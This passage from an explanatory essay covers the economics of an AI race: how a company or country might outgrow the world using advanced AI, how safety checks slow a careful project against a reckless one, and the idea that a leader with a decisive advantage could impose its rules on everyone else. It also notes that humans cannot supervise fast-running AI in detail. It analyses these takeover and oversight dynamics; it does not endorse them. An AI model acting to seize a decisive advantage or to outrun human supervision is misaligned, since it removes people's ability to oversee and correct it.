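To outgrow the rest of the world, the company would need physical capital as well as AI. Forethought's essay puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before losing its monopoly on the best AI, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. When the essay came out, its author expected capital to double about once a year soon after human-level AI, and at that rate nine doublings would take nine years. The author later thought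 faster doubling was more plausible, because the AI available after an intelligence explosion would be far better than human-level.

A country has a better chance, since it starts with far more capital. Under hyperbolic growth, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one, so a lead in size can widen just as a lead in time can. But this can work against the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. The leader would therefore need to produce more than half of world output before it could cut the others off without falling behind, and it would also have to stop them from copying its technology.

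Even then, the other countries would catch up once the leader had reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests that the leader might take resources the others could not get back. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country claimed most of the rest while it was ahead, it would still have a larger share of resources after everyone had the same technology. This is one of the few routes to a lasting advantage that don't require staying ahead in technology, but it requires a huge amount of construction in space, so it would be of little use to a project with a seven-day lead.

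### The cost of being careful

The arithmetic so far assumes that the leader moves at full speed. Yudkowsky points out that a project trying to build a safe AI probably could not. It might require the AI to prove that each change to its own code preserves important properties, such as its goals. The AI could not do this until it was good at computer science, so the project would have to delay some kinds of self-improvement. Yudkowsky considers this a significant handicap against less restrained competitors, even for a project with more hardware or cleverer researchers.

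Suppose a careful project is 30 days ahead of a reckless one, and checking adds 10 percent to the time the careful project needs for each improvement. The reckless project catches up after 330 days. If checking doubles the time, it catches up after 60 days, or after 14 if the lead was only seven days. These figures don't depend on the shape of the growth curve.

Checks that take a fixed amount of time would be a bigger problem, because they take up a larger share of each round as the other work speeds up. A one-day review adds little to a three-month project, but it makes a one-hour improvement take 25 times as long. By Ord's result, ability can't become infinite in finite time unless the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter. A project that requires a one-day review for every round therefore can't grow hyperbolically, though a rival without reviews might.

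The project may be able to reduce the delay. Yudkowsky suggests showing that a whole class of changes can't cause catastrophic errors, then letting the AI make those changes freely. The project could also start with a larger lead. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to give a careful project enough money, computing power and talented researchers to stay ahead. Which of these would help most depends on whether hardware or ideas matter more.

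Gan's model is more encouraging for a careful leader, because the rival depends so heavily on copying. The leader can stop improving its AI and work on safety research for up to twelve months before the rival catches up. In the model's main scenario, it can also keep its lead by devoting only about 0.9 percent of its compute to making its AI more capable, although at 0.5 percent, with 25 percent spent on safety, the rival overtakes it after about 20 months. But if the projects share nothing, as in the local scenario, the leader can stop only for as long as its original lead before the rival catches up. Growing stocks of chips also shorten the time available. If both projects paused and the rival secretly started again two years later, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

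Giving an AI more computing power lets it think faster or run more copies, but people can't supervise it in detail at that speed. Shulman and Armstrong therefore expected competition to make the projects that were most optimistic or careless about the risks more likely to take the lead. They also saw a possible benefit in a decisive advantage. If the leader's early systems did not cause a catastrophe, the leader could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else and then develop later systems slowly.
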